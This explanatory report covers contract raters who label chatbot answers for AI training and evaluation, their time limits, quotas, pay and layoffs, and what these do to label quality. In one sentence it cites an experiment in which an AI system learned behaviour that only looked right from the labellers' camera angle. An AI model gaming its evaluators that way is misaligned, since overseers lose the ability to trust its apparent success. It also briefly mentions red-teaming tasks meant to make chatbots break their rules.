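# Time limits, quotas and unfamiliar subjects in contract AI rating, and what they do to label quality

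## What do contract raters do, and what makes a label good?

Contract raters judge AI chatbots' answers for an AI company without being its employees. Most work for an outside firm, called the vendor, and some freelance. They compare answers, score them, mark the harmful ones and sometimes rewrite them. Each judgement they record is a label, and AI companies use labels to train chatbots and to measure how good they are.

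Complaints about the work go back to 2023, when raters on Google's chatbot Bard objected to the pace. Bansal (2025) reported in the Guardian article *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart* that raters on Bard's successor, Gemini, later described tasks timed in minutes, pressure to finish more of them, and questions on subjects they knew nothing about. How such conditions affect a label depends on how much the rater has to do in the time allowed and on what counts as a good label.

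### One task from start to finish

Outsiders seldom see the instructions that raters work from. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (last revised in September 2026), counts collecting data from raters among the most opaque parts of training. The chip maker NVIDIA is an exception. It released about 40,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, along with the raters' guidelines, in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), so readers can follow a task from start to finish.

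For example, those guidelines include a question about how many times Spain has won the European football championship. One chatbot answers "three times" and lists 1964, 2008 and 2012. Suppose another answers "four times" and adds 2024.

The rater first decides whether to judge the task at all. Reasons to skip it include personal data, a request for medical, legal or financial advice, unsafe content, and code in a batch meant for people who do not program. Flagging any one of these ends the task. The football question has none of these problems, so the rater goes on to judge it.

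The rater now scores each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness. The first answer was right until July 2024, when Spain won again, so the rater ticks a box for outdated information and takes points off, unless the answer gives the date up to which it is correct. The rater may check facts with a search engine but not with a chatbot. The rater then writes 50 to 250 words on the helpfulness of each answer. Next, the rater picks one of six options ranging from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", explains the choice in 10 to 50 words, and submits the task. Three to five people do each task independently.

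The average task in the set takes longer than a football question. The conversation before the answers averages about 2,600 characters and each answer about 1,700, so a rater has to read some 6,000 characters, or around 1,000 English words, before starting to check anything. The written part adds between 110 and 550 words.

Rating work for Google is much the same. A rater at GlobalLogic, one of Google's vendors, told Bansal that she saw a prompt and two answers, chose the answer that fitted the guidelines better, and rated both for violations, factuality (whether they were true) and groundedness (whether they cited accurate sources). Other raters then got the same case. A colleague said each answer was about 500 words, sometimes more, and the time limit had been cut to 15 minutes.

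The main kinds of task are these:

- Pairwise comparison, where the rater picks the better of two answers and often states by how much. Companies usually train on comparisons and keep scores as extra information, according to Lambert. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, give a practical reason: people found it hard to put consistent fine-grained numbers on an answer, and in tests with simulated judgements comparisons worked almost as well.
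- Scores for a single answer, such as truthfulness or helpfulness from 1 to 5.
- Safety flags. Rachael Sawyer, a GlobalLogic rater, began by checking summaries of meeting notes and ended up marking violent and sexual material full time.
- Rewriting, where the rater corrects the answer or produces a better one. Some raters also write the prompts, including ones that they hope will trip the model up.

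Comparing two answers can be easier than scoring them for truthfulness. If one of two answers about football is gibberish, the rater can choose the other without checking any facts. But if both are fluent and differ by one date, the rater needs the facts whether comparing or scoring them.

### From the AI company to the rater

Google buys rating work from several vendors. In 2023 workers at two of them, Appen and Accenture, reviewed Bard's answers for as little as $14 an hour, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. GlobalLogic, owned by the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi, started the same year with 25 raters. Fraizer (2025) reports in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* that when GlobalLogic could not hire fast enough, it turned to staffing agencies. Workers hired through the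 agencies earned about two-thirds of their colleagues' wages after the agencies took their share. Shannon Wait, an organiser with the Alphabet Workers Union, estimated for Fraizer that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors, but there is no public count to check this estimate against.

GlobalLogic divides its raters into generalist raters, who start at $16 an hour, and "super raters", who start at $21, according to workers who spoke to Bansal. The number of super raters grew to almost 2,000, but after layoffs in 2025 the two classes together had roughly 1,500 raters. Super raters usually hold a master's degree or a doctorate but do the same kind of work as the generalists, Fraizer reports. Many of the early recruits were teachers. Some small groups of super raters have specialised knowledge, but a super rater is not generally an expert on the question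 they are given. Researchers use the term differently. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) uses it for labellers whom researchers picked for good performance, for example because their labels matched the researchers' own.

Other AI companies buy labels through similar chains, at very different scales. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the vendor Scale AI for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022). Scale AI and a second vendor, Translated, recruited more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions for NVIDIA's dataset. Those who worked on science questions had to hold a relevant degree, and those who worked on code needed experience as software engineers.

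The AI company and the vendor together set the raters' instructions. Lambert describes a typical contract as about six weeks of weekly deliveries, in which the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Responsibility for working conditions is less settled. Google told Fraizer that Hitachi employs the GlobalLogic raters and is responsible for their conditions. The US labour board ruled in January 2025 that Google was a joint employer of a different group of contractors, but a court nullified that decision in April. Working through a vendor also leaves raters with little information. One told Bansal that she and her colleagues had no idea how their work was used.

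### What the labels are for

Comparisons matter most for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a model towards answers that people prefer. Raters compare pairs of answers, and engineers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which scores an answer to a given prompt. Training adjusts the reward model until it tends to score the answers raters chose higher than those they rejected. The process can then run without people. A chatbot that can already follow requests produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot towards answers that score well. Tens of thousands of labels can therefore influence the scores of a great many answers that no rater saw. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer need not be correct, since it only has to be preferred to the alternative. One round of labels is also not enough, because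 a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on answers unlike those it learned from. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers therefore collected new comparisons for each new version of the chatbot.

The same kind of rating can also be used only for measurement. A company shows raters answers from an old and a new version in random order and counts how often the new one wins, or it averages the truthfulness scores, without using the results for training. Google says its raters' work helps to measure its systems and that the ratings "do not directly impact" its models. Raters may see the same screen whether their ratings are used for training or measurement. Ziegler and colleagues called it perilous to use the same pool of people for both purposes. A model that wins with the raters who trained it has learned to satisfy those raters, including their quirks, and its makers may care about something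 else.

### What makes a label good

A label is accurate if it matches the judgement a careful expert would reach under the same guidelines with enough time. Agreement is how often raters give the same label. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that researchers who screen labellers check them against one another for consistency and against experts to decide whom to keep.

Checking raters against one another is much cheaper, but it can mislead badly. Three raters answering the football question might remember Spain's wins of 2008 and 2012, find 1964 on an outdated web page, and choose "three times". They would all agree and all be wrong. A fourth rater who relied on the same page would make the label look even more reliable.

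If one of the three raters had clicked the wrong button, the other two would have outvoted the mistake. That would be random error, which falls in either direction and shrinks when a company averages many labels. The outdated page caused systematic error, where raters make mistakes in the same direction and more labels do not help. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes one such error, in which raters tend to favour assertive answers over factual ones because facts are hard to judge without outside help. The survey also describes an experiment in which an AI system learned a behaviour that looked right only from the labellers' camera angle. They all had the same view, so none of them could correct the others.

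A tendency toward strong or hedged verdicts can also come from the vendor. In NVIDIA's data, raters from Scale AI gave more strong verdicts, while raters from Translated gave more hedged ones. Wang and colleagues think the vendors may have trained their raters differently, though they say Translated's prompts may simply have been easier.

It is not always clear whether a label is correct. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) describes a case in which seven labellers compared two summaries of a post by a bride anxious about shopping for a dress without her mother. Four chose a summary that said she had doubts about trying on dresses, which she had never expressed. Three chose one that was wholly accurate but missed most of the post. The instructions told labellers to give more weight to the essence of a post than to accuracy, so the four may have been following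 them rather than making a mistake. The researchers chose this case from ten disputed ones to show that conflict, so it does not indicate how often the conflict occurs. An expert's verdict is a fair standard for judging labels only if the expert works from the same instructions as the labellers.

### How often labellers and researchers agree

The earliest agreement rates cited here measure how often paid labellers agreed with the researchers who designed the task. *HREF* (2024) and *TaP* (2025) report newer rates for agreement between raters.

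| Year | Work | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with each other, best of four texts | about 60% |
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with labellers, best of four texts | 38% (happy tone), 46% (summaries) |
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other, better of two summaries | 73% |
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with labellers, better of two summaries | 77% |
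| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | Screened labellers with each other | 72.6% |
| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened labellers with each other | 77.3% |
| 2024 | *HREF* | Raters with each other | 67% |
| 2025 | *TaP* | Raters with each other, two answers or a tie | nearly 80% |

The rows have different baselines, because two people guessing at random agree 25% of the time when choosing among four texts and 50% when choosing between two. On a scale from 0% for chance to 100% for full agreement, researchers and labellers scored 28% on summaries in 2019 and 54% in 2020. The labellers had moved closer to the researchers, while agreement among the researchers themselves stayed at about 46%. In between, according to Kaufmann and colleagues, Stiennon's team had given labellers detailed instructions, direct contact with the researchers and feedback on their work, which are very different conditions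 from those Google's raters describe. However, the 2019 and 2020 projects also differed in other ways, and nobody isolated the effect of the training.

The 77% figure measures agreement, not accuracy. The tasks had no answer key, and Ziegler and colleagues state that theirs had no unambiguous truth to compare with. Even when a task has a right answer, the agreement rate does not show how often raters choose it. Two equally good raters who choose between two answers and make their mistakes independently will agree about 73% of the time if each is right in 84% of cases, but also if each is right in only 16%. If they share their mistakes, any level of agreement is compatible with almost any level of accuracy.

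The 2022 figures also call for caution, because labellers who had passed no screening test agreed with each other more often than those who had. Filtering can also raise measured agreement. Wang and colleagues report a score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, after keeping only the three labels per task that were closest together and dropping tasks where even those were far apart. They list this filtering as one reason for the high score.

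The early comparisons between raters and researchers also used tasks that take no special knowledge, such as checking a summary against a Reddit post or judging whether a sentence sounds happy. One GlobalLogic rater had to work on an answer about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. An AI researcher would be as much a layperson on that subject as the rater, so agreement between them would not show that the answer was medically correct.

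## How much time did Google's raters get, and how was it enforced?

Google has paid people to rate its search results since at least 2005. In early 2023, as it prepared to release Bard, it moved some of them to judging chatbot answers. Most public evidence about the raters' time limits dates from the next three years and comes from a small number of people.

### Search raters start judging a chatbot

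In the spring of 2023, raters described the new tasks to the news site Insider. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*, a trade-press summary of Insider's article, says the work had begun in January. Raters compared pairs of answers, and each task had its own time limit, from 60 seconds to several minutes. Some raters said they didn't have time to find out which answer was right, so they guessed, especially on technical subjects. One unnamed rater compared the job to doing three hours of research for a 60-second task.

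A 60-second limit is worse the longer the answers are, and the summary does not give their length. An adult reads roughly 250 words of English a minute, so a minute is enough to read two short paragraphs and pick one, but not to look anything up.

The raters were already campaigning for better pay when the chatbot work arrived. They began meeting and organising online in 2022 with help from the Alphabet Workers Union, according to Michigan Public (2023). In May of that year, the union published an open letter asking Google to raise the raters' wages. The union, whose members include Google employees and contractors, is connected to much of the evidence that follows.

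### The letter to two senators

On 15 May 2023, Ed Stackhouse, a rater who worked for the vendor Appen, wrote to the two senators who were to lead a hearing on AI the next day. He wrote that raters "are often not given enough time to evaluate longer responses" and warned that this could lead to a faulty and more dangerous product. *Raters helped train Google's AI. But after speaking out, they were fired*, a newspaper report from that June, quotes his letter.

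The Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), lists the letter among the documents submitted by the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal. The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and the scientist Gary Marcus; no rater testified. The record confirms that Stackhouse complained formally and under his own name, but nobody questioned him about the limits at the hearing.

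Michelle Curtis, an Appen rater in Idaho, told the newspaper that with Bard, a rater might get five minutes for a long explanation of what caused the Civil War, which she considered impossible. As a rough estimate, a 400-word answer takes a little over a minute and a half to read. If it makes ten factual claims, that leaves about 20 seconds to check each one. A rater could confirm a date in that time, but could hardly weigh a disputed explanation of why the war began.

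Appen dismissed Stackhouse, Curtis and four other raters on 31 May, 16 days after the letter. It told them the reason was "business conditions". *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), published by Bloomberg, reported that the six doubted this, partly because they had just received several emails offering bonuses for working longer hours on AI products. The Alphabet Workers Union took their case to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects workers' right to organise. The union's announcement of the charges, *Workers Behind Google Search & Bard Results Illegally Fired for Speaking Out* (2023), named Google and Appen as joint employers.

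On 23 June, nine days after the charges, Appen told the six it would reinstate them with back pay, the union announced in *Huge Win for Google Workers Union* (2023). Such cases usually take months, so the reinstatement came too early for a ruling on Appen's motives. It also doesn't show whether five minutes was enough for the Civil War answer. However, the dismissals may have made other raters more reluctant to talk. The union said non-disclosure agreements already discouraged thousands of contract workers from speaking out, and the contractors who spoke to Bloomberg that summer asked not to be named because they feared losing their jobs.

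### Three minutes and a "quick web search"

Alba's article of 12 July 2023 is the strongest of the 2023 accounts because it draws on documents as well as interviews. Six current Google contract workers said their workload and the complexity of their tasks had grown over the previous year. Documents that contractors shared with Bloomberg set deadlines for auditing answers, some as short as three minutes. Pay could be as low as $14 an hour, and the workers said they had received little training.

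The documents also contain the instructions that raters had to apply in that time. Raters judged whether an answer was helpful using six-point guidelines that covered qualities such as specificity, freshness and coherence. They also had to make sure that the answer contained nothing inaccurate, deceptive or misleading, for which they could rely on what they already knew or on a "quick web search". Under the guidelines, they did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check".

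One example in the guidelines was an answer to the question "Who is Michael Jackson?" that dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983, though it came out in 1988. The guidelines described this as a minor mistake in an answer to that question.

These instructions make the three-minute limit easier to understand. A rater who did one quick search, missed a wrong date and called the answer helpful may have done what Google wanted. The label could even be accurate, in that a careful expert following the same guidelines might have chosen it too. It would record how helpful the answer looked to a reasonably attentive reader. The risk is that someone later treats it as evidence that the answer is true.

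Still, raters probably could not always follow both parts of the instructions. Ruling out misleading content sometimes takes more than a quick search, particularly when a small mistake could matter, as with a medication dose. Google responded that some workers worried about accuracy may have been rating tone, presentation or other qualities. This is a fair point about some tasks, since three minutes may be enough to judge tone. But Alba also reports that raters often had to decide whether an answer contained verifiable evidence.

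The pressure took a different form at Accenture, where workers wrote creative responses to Bard prompts, such as a poem about dragons in the style of Shakespeare, and some debugged code. People familiar with the work, whom Alba does not name, said the job was to file as many responses as possible each day. Workers can feel pressure to raise their daily total even when individual tasks aren't timed.

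Stackhouse and other workers said a comments field on each task was raters' only way to tell Google that a time limit was too short.

### What happened to slow raters

Ed Stackhouse had been a Google rater for ten years and earned $14.50 an hour. He said in a union press release on 13 September 2023 that raters often had two or three minutes for a task that took ten minutes to verify (*Statement from Ed Stackhouse, Google rater, AI worker*).

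Suppose a rater opens a task with a three-minute limit and sees that checking it properly will take ten. By Stackhouse's account, the rater has three options:

- Take the full ten minutes. If a rater takes too long, an automated system can lock the account for low productivity. The rater then has no paid work until someone resolves the problem, which can take days or weeks.
- Release the task, meaning hand it back undone. Raters had permission to do this when the time was too short, but releasing too many tasks could also lead to a lockout.
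- Submit a rating within three minutes, with most of the checking undone.

Stackhouse said most raters chose to rate as accurately as they could in the time they had. They had a financial reason to do so, since at his wage, someone who normally works 20 hours a week would lose $290 for each week of a lockout. Stackhouse did not say how many slow or released tasks triggered a lockout, and Alba reports that he and other workers found the grading of their work mysterious. A rater who doesn't know the number has good reason to stay well below it.

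He also said the limits seemed random. If so, a three-minute limit could be generous for a simple question with a short answer but unworkable for a long answer full of figures. The average limit might look reasonable even if the hardest tasks, where a careful rater is most useful, got far too little time. His letter to the senators had complained specifically about longer responses.

In July, Stackhouse had told Alba that "a type of AI" was flagging raters for taking their time. Before he made his September statement, Google disputed that AI automatically flagged workers for exceeding time targets and said Appen was responsible for all performance reviews. Appen did not respond to Alba's questions.

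Google's denial is quite narrow. As Alba reports it, Google did not deny that time targets existed. Appen could have run its own flagging system, a manager could have reviewed a list of slow workers, or a simple rule could have counted late tasks, which Google might not call AI. A rater who suddenly cannot log in cannot tell which of these happened. But the evidence for lockouts is also weaker than the evidence for three-minute limits. It consists mainly of a named rater's description, and none of these accounts cites an internal document about lockouts.

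On the day of Stackhouse's statement, eight members of Congress wrote to the heads of Google and eight other companies about the people who label data for AI. In the letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2023), they asked whether each company had a process to ensure that workers got enough time per task for the product to be accurate. They also asked whether a worker could appeal to a human when an algorithm flagged an account for suspension. They requested written answers by 11 October.

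The footnotes in the lawmakers' letter suggest that it does not independently confirm the raters' complaints. The letter cites a May 2023 post by the Alphabet Workers Union for its claim that workers may have little time to assess whether an answer is safe. Its passage on lockouts cites sources about other labour platforms, including Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online for piece rates. Stackhouse also discussed the letter with Verdict, a technology news site, and described an "unimaginable" daily volume of work, tight time limits and the threat of punishment. That interview adds a little detail, but it comes from the same rater.

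### Who set the time limits?

In June 2023 Google spokesperson Courtenay Mencini said Appen was responsible for its employees' working conditions, including the tasks assigned to them. In July Google told Alba that it was "simply not the employer of any of these workers" and that suppliers determined their pay, hours and tasks.

Toni Allen, who rated search results from her home in Oklahoma and was secretary of the Alphabet Workers Union, disagreed. In her Fortune opinion piece, *I'm paid $14 an hour to rate AI-generated Google search results* (Allen, 2024), she wrote that "Google assigns our time limits". She logged into Google's portal, followed Google's guidelines, and had a few minutes to label each result as good or poor, which she said was less than the job required. By then AI had generated most of the results she evaluated, and her instructions were to check their facts by googling.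 Her piece suggests that similar limits applied to AI-written search results as well as to Bard.

Google and Allen could both be partly right. Google may have built the timer into its platform, while the vendor decided what to do about raters who overran it. Google's statements cover pay, hours, assigned tasks and performance reviews, but do not directly address who set the time limit. If Google set it, a vendor could be more lenient with slow raters but could not give them more time.

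Both sides also have legal reasons to describe the arrangement as they do. If the labour board considers Google a joint employer, Google may have to bargain with the raters' union. Allen reports that in April 2024 Google dropped its requirement that suppliers pay at least $15 an hour plus health benefits. A spokesperson told Reuters that the change clarified that Google "is not, and has never been" the employer of its suppliers' workers. The union had named Google as a joint employer in its 2023 charges. A contract between Google and a vendor might settle who sets the time limits, but neither Google nor the raters have cited one.

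### GlobalLogic in 2024 and 2025

Most of the time limits that GlobalLogic raters described were longer than those at Appen. The unnamed rater who told Bansal about a 15-minute limit previously had 30 minutes per task.

Reading two 500-word answers takes about four minutes. That leaves 26 minutes for checking and scoring under the old 30-minute limit and 11 under the new 15-minute one, a cut of 58%. Fifteen minutes is still five times the shortest limit in the Bloomberg documents, but these were long answers, and researching a few claims could easily use up 11 minutes.

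Other GlobalLogic work had shorter limits. Rachael Sawyer had ten minutes for each moderation task. In 2025 Wired reported on a GlobalLogic project with a five-minute limit, where a supervisor reportedly told raters to "just get the numbers done". These figures do not show a simple trend over time because the tasks were so different. For example, deciding whether a text is violent may take less research than checking a medical answer.

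Workloads grew on at least one team after GlobalLogic laid off hundreds of people in early 2025. Fraizer reports that when managers told the team to expect more work, the rater Michael Bailey said his laid-off colleagues would have been useful. Content moderators also had to stay 97% accurate under new restrictions on asking each other questions.

More layoffs followed later that year. Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors*, which relies on Wired's reporting, says more than 200 contractors lost their jobs, most of them at GlobalLogic. Some heard the project was in a "ramp-down". Others believed they were really laid off for complaining about pay and conditions, and two filed complaints with the labour board. Google again said that GlobalLogic was responsible for its employees' working conditions.

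Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right. Elon Musk's company xAI cut more than 500 data-labelling jobs at around the same time, and Google was reportedly developing a model that could rate answers itself. Both make an ordinary business decision plausible. The dismissals of individual organisers look more suspicious. Ricardo Levario, a prominent union member, filed a whistleblower complaint with Hitachi. GlobalLogic's head of human resources replied just before nine on the Monday morning, and by one o'clock Levario had lost his job. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer.

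GlobalLogic also made it harder for raters to share information with each other. In January 2025 Levario and other union members sent all 1,800 of their colleagues a survey about pay and working conditions through the company's social channels. Two weeks later GlobalLogic banned workers from using those channels during working hours. Fortune (2025) quotes a manager who encouraged workers to share jokes but said not everybody needed to take part in discussions of "one-on-one issues".

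### How strong is the evidence?

The published limits differ a great deal in what supports them.

| Date | Task | Time allowed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Choosing the better of two chatbot answers | 60 seconds to several minutes | Insider, as summarised by Search Engine Land |
| June 2023 | Evaluating a detailed answer on the Civil War | 5 minutes | Named rater, Michelle Curtis |
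| July 2023 | Auditing chatbot answers | As little as 3 minutes | Documents seen by Bloomberg, in Alba |
| September 2023 | Tasks that take 10 minutes to verify | 2 or 3 minutes | Named rater, Stackhouse |
| May 2024 | Judging search results, mostly AI-generated | "A few minutes" | Named rater, Allen |
| 2024–2025 | Rating answers of about 500 words | 30 minutes, later 15 | Unnamed GlobalLogic rater, in the Guardian |
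| 2024–2025 | Moderating harmful content | 10 minutes | Named rater, Rachael Sawyer |
| 2025 | A GlobalLogic project | 5 minutes | Wired |

The three-minute limit in the Bloomberg documents is the best-supported figure, and it makes the similar figures from Curtis and Stackhouse more believable. The raters' estimates of how long a task should have taken are harder to check. Stackhouse, an experienced rater, put it at ten minutes, but a rater who did less checking, as the guidelines allowed, could finish sooner.

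There are also fewer independent witnesses than the number of articles suggests. Stackhouse wrote the letter to the senators, spoke to Alba, issued the September statement and gave the interview to Verdict. Curtis was in the same group of organisers, and Allen was an officer of the union that supported them. These people had a cause to promote, and linking their conditions to dangerous AI was a good way to get attention for it.

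That doesn't mean the raters invented the time limits. The workers' main demands were usually about money and job security. Fraizer reports that the GlobalLogic raters' demand letter of April 2025 asked for fairer pay and more secure jobs. The Christian Science Monitor reports that about 120 prompt engineers on Google's chatbot joined a WhatsApp group to fight for better wages. The GlobalLogic raters described tight limits two years after the Appen raters did, at a different vendor and on different tasks. This is some evidence that the complaint did not come only from a few unhappy people at Appen, though the same union was helping both groups.

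Raters with comfortable time limits have little reason to contact a journalist, so the published cases probably include more bad ones than a random sample would. But raters who have signed non-disclosure agreements and watched colleagues lose their jobs may keep quiet about equally bad conditions, which could bias the published cases the other way.

The biggest gap is that nobody has published the distribution of task times. Bloomberg's documents would support the phrase "as short as three minutes" if nearly every task had a three-minute limit, or if only one in twenty did and the rest had twenty minutes. The effect on Google's labels would be very different in those two cases.

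It is also unclear how strict the limits were. Alba uses both "deadlines" and "time targets", and Stackhouse describes a system in which raters could overrun but might face a penalty afterwards. Stackhouse does not say whether the penalty depended on a rater's average speed or on the time taken for each task. Raters could use time saved on easy tasks for hard ones only if it depended on the average.

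Google or its vendors could probably answer these questions from their own records. The useful figures would be the time limit for each task, the time the rater took, the length of the answers, and how often raters ran over the limit or released a task. Levario's survey could have given a rougher picture from the workers' side, but Fraizer reports no results from it.

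## Do raters for other AI companies work under the same limits?

Raters for other AI companies describe many of the same pressures, but time limits and penalties differ between vendors. Some raters get five minutes for a task and others get several hours. A rater who goes over the limit may lose a few minutes' pay at one vendor and the whole job at another.

### A survey of 160 data workers

The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, published *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* in September 2025 with TechEquity, a group that campaigns on economic fairness in the tech industry. The report draws on a survey of 160 people, conducted between April and July 2025, and on hour-long interviews with 15 of them. Union members tested the questions, and the organisers then shared the survey on social media and through worker networks. It was open to adults in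 the United States who had worked on data for AI systems in the previous six months, for example by rating answers or moderating content.

Respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. Their median pay was $15 an hour.

Many vendors set an "average estimated time" for each task. 69% of respondents had to meet one, and more than half of those (at least 35% of all respondents, or about 55 people) said it was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% escalated or skipped tasks at least occasionally because the time was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. Skipping can protect label quality because the rater doesn't record a guess, but this benefit is lost if the task then goes to someone who rushes and guesses instead.

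When asked about training, 20% of respondents said they got tasks they weren't adequately trained for several times a day, 26% said several times a week, and 37% said at least once a month, while 13% said this never happened. The headline figure, that 87% "regularly" get such tasks, therefore includes everyone who didn't answer "never". A better figure for those who face the problem every week is 46%.

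Lack of training is also different from lack of expertise. A rater may have mastered the vendor's scoring without knowing any medicine, and a doctor may have the opposite problem.

Only 14% of respondents said the metrics for staying in good standing were completely clear, while 50% called them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. Thirty-one percent had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. The suspension figures make Stackhouse's description of lockouts at Appen more believable, though people can lose access for reasons other than slowness. One former Outlier worker was suspended for three months for supposedly breaking community guidelines, until a manager got the decision reversed.

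Some of the complaints were about instructions rather than time. A fact checker in Florida told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that instructions often went through three or four revisions in a row, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of poor or unusable work. Nobody has tested that guess. If it is even roughly right, longer time limits alone would not prevent most bad labels.

### What a union-led sample can show

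The survey probably over-represents people with complaints, as the press accounts of Google's raters do. TechEquity and AWU-CWA told participants on the form, *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, that the results would support organisations "working to build worker power". In the press release, *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025), the union's president said the results confirmed what members had been saying for years, and called on data workers to join.

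The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how common short limits are. AWU-CWA and TechEquity think tens of thousands of people in the US do this work. If the number is 20,000, the 55 or so respondents who found their time limits too short are about 0.3% of them. Judging from the survey alone, the true share could be close to that or well over half.

The sample may also miss some of the worst cases. Anyone who had left the work more than six months earlier was ineligible, including people who quit because of the time limits.

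The survey is better at showing what kinds of limits and penalties exist. It reached raters at many vendors, and their answers weren't all negative. About half called their training moderately effective, and many liked the flexible hours enough to want to stay. But the published percentages include GlobalLogic's raters and some Telus raters who work on Google products, so the survey isn't fully independent of the evidence about Google. It also records only opinions about accuracy, because nobody compared the respondents' labels with correct ones.

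### Four ways to pay a rater

The pressure a time limit puts on a rater depends on how the vendor pays. A rater on $14 an hour, the rate a Telus search rater in Missouri reported in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, might open a task that has an expected time of five minutes but takes ten to judge properly. At that rate, five minutes of work is worth $1.17 and ten minutes is worth $2.33.

- **Hourly pay with a timer.** The rater takes ten minutes and earns $2.33, so being careful costs nothing on this task. The pressure comes from what the vendor may do afterwards to people who exceed the target. Hourly pay on its own gives raters a reason to work slowly, which helps explain why vendors add a timer.
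- **Pay per task.** If the vendor pays $1.17 for each finished task, a rater who takes three minutes earns about $23 an hour and one who takes ten earns $7. Each extra minute of checking lowers the hourly wage, even on a task with no time limit. A buyer may also reject the work, and some raters said they never learned why.
- **Pay capped at an expected time.** The vendor pays by the minute for the first five minutes and nothing after that. Rushing through in three minutes doesn't raise the hourly wage, but the second five minutes are unpaid, so a careful rater again earns $7 an hour.
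- **A daily quota.** A quota of 96 tasks in eight hours allows an average of five minutes each. The rater can spend ten minutes on this task by saving five elsewhere. If one task in ten needs 15 minutes, the other nine have to take just under four minutes each, so the hard tasks take time away from the easy ones.

A Telus worker who checked YouTube videos for rule violations described the third arrangement. The expected time could be five minutes for a three-hour video, and if the worker took ten minutes, Telus paid for five. YouTube is a Google service, so this adds to the penalties that Google's raters described, though the vendor is different.

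Scale AI's Outlier platform has used a harsher version of the cap. According to a former worker in the same survey, some projects had a maximum time, such as one hour, after which the task expired and the worker got no pay for it. This gives even careful raters good reason to submit whatever they have done as the deadline approaches.

The same worker sometimes had two hours to make a chatbot break its rules, and earned nothing if it didn't. Pay for this task depends on the chatbot's behavior as well as the worker's effort, so the work pays worse as the chatbot gets better at following its rules.

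An Outlier project with an average target of five minutes sometimes included essay-length texts, which the worker had to read, grade and comment on. A 1,000-word essay takes about four minutes to read, leaving about one minute to grade it and write comments.

In *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) describes another way to enforce a time limit. Brad Salomons matched images, reviewed AI output and wrote some prompts for a vendor he doesn't name in the post. If he went over the time for a task, the software gave it to someone else. He thought a few more seconds would sometimes have produced better work. A vendor that does this loses the first rater's partly finished judgement and has to pay for a second one, which may be just as rushed.

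Daily quotas come up less often in these accounts than limits on single tasks. The closest example to a quota from Outlier concerns quality scores. A business expert said that managers discouraged an appeal when a reviewer without business expertise marked an answer down. The managers called it "a numbers game" and advised doing more good tasks to raise the average.

Two anonymous reviews of Outlier on the job site Glassdoor describe further pressures. *Pitiful pay and lack of tasks* (2025) complains that the platform didn't count time spent on other web pages, although the tasks required checking answers against outside sources. This checking was about half of the reviewer's work and, if the complaint is accurate, it was unpaid. *Abusive practices, sketchy payment* (2025) says many projects dropped people who worked less than a weekly minimum of hours. But Outlier's *Frequently asked questions*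 page states that contributors can choose their hours. Nobody can check an anonymous review, so these two deserve much less weight than the interviews.

### Specialists on a timer

AI companies increasingly hire professionals for this work. The Turkish news site Bianet reported in October 2026 that platforms such as Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 recruit lawyers, bankers, programmers and journalists and supply them to AI companies.

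Besides comparing answers, many of these specialists write difficult prompts, ideal answers, and rubrics, which are checklists for judging an answer. Other workers then use the rubrics to grade chatbots. If a hurried lawyer leaves an important point off a rubric, the omission can affect every grade based on it.

Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine, *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026). Many had worked for Mercor, a start-up whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Nearly all the interviewees said that as projects continued, they were asked to do more in less time and for less pay.

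The clearest figures come from a retail expert who wrote requests for inventory dashboards that a chatbot would fail to build. Her target fell from eight hours per task to five, then to three and a half. That is a 56% cut, slightly more than GlobalLogic's from 30 minutes to 15. Three and a half hours may be far too little time to find a realistic request that a good chatbot can't fulfill and write the criteria for judging its response, though it would be plenty for rating a short answer.

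Chris, who used to work in reality television, told Dzieza that he saw colleagues post on Slack, the project's chat service, that they had gone over the target on a tricky task, and that they were gone the next day. He began to turn off the time-tracking software while he read instructions. When he went over the target, he turned it off and kept working for free.

This unpaid work may preserve the quality of a task, but it also hides how long the task takes. If enough people do it, the vendor's records will show experts meeting a target of three and a half hours when they need five. A manager who relies on those records would see no reason to raise the target and might lower it again.

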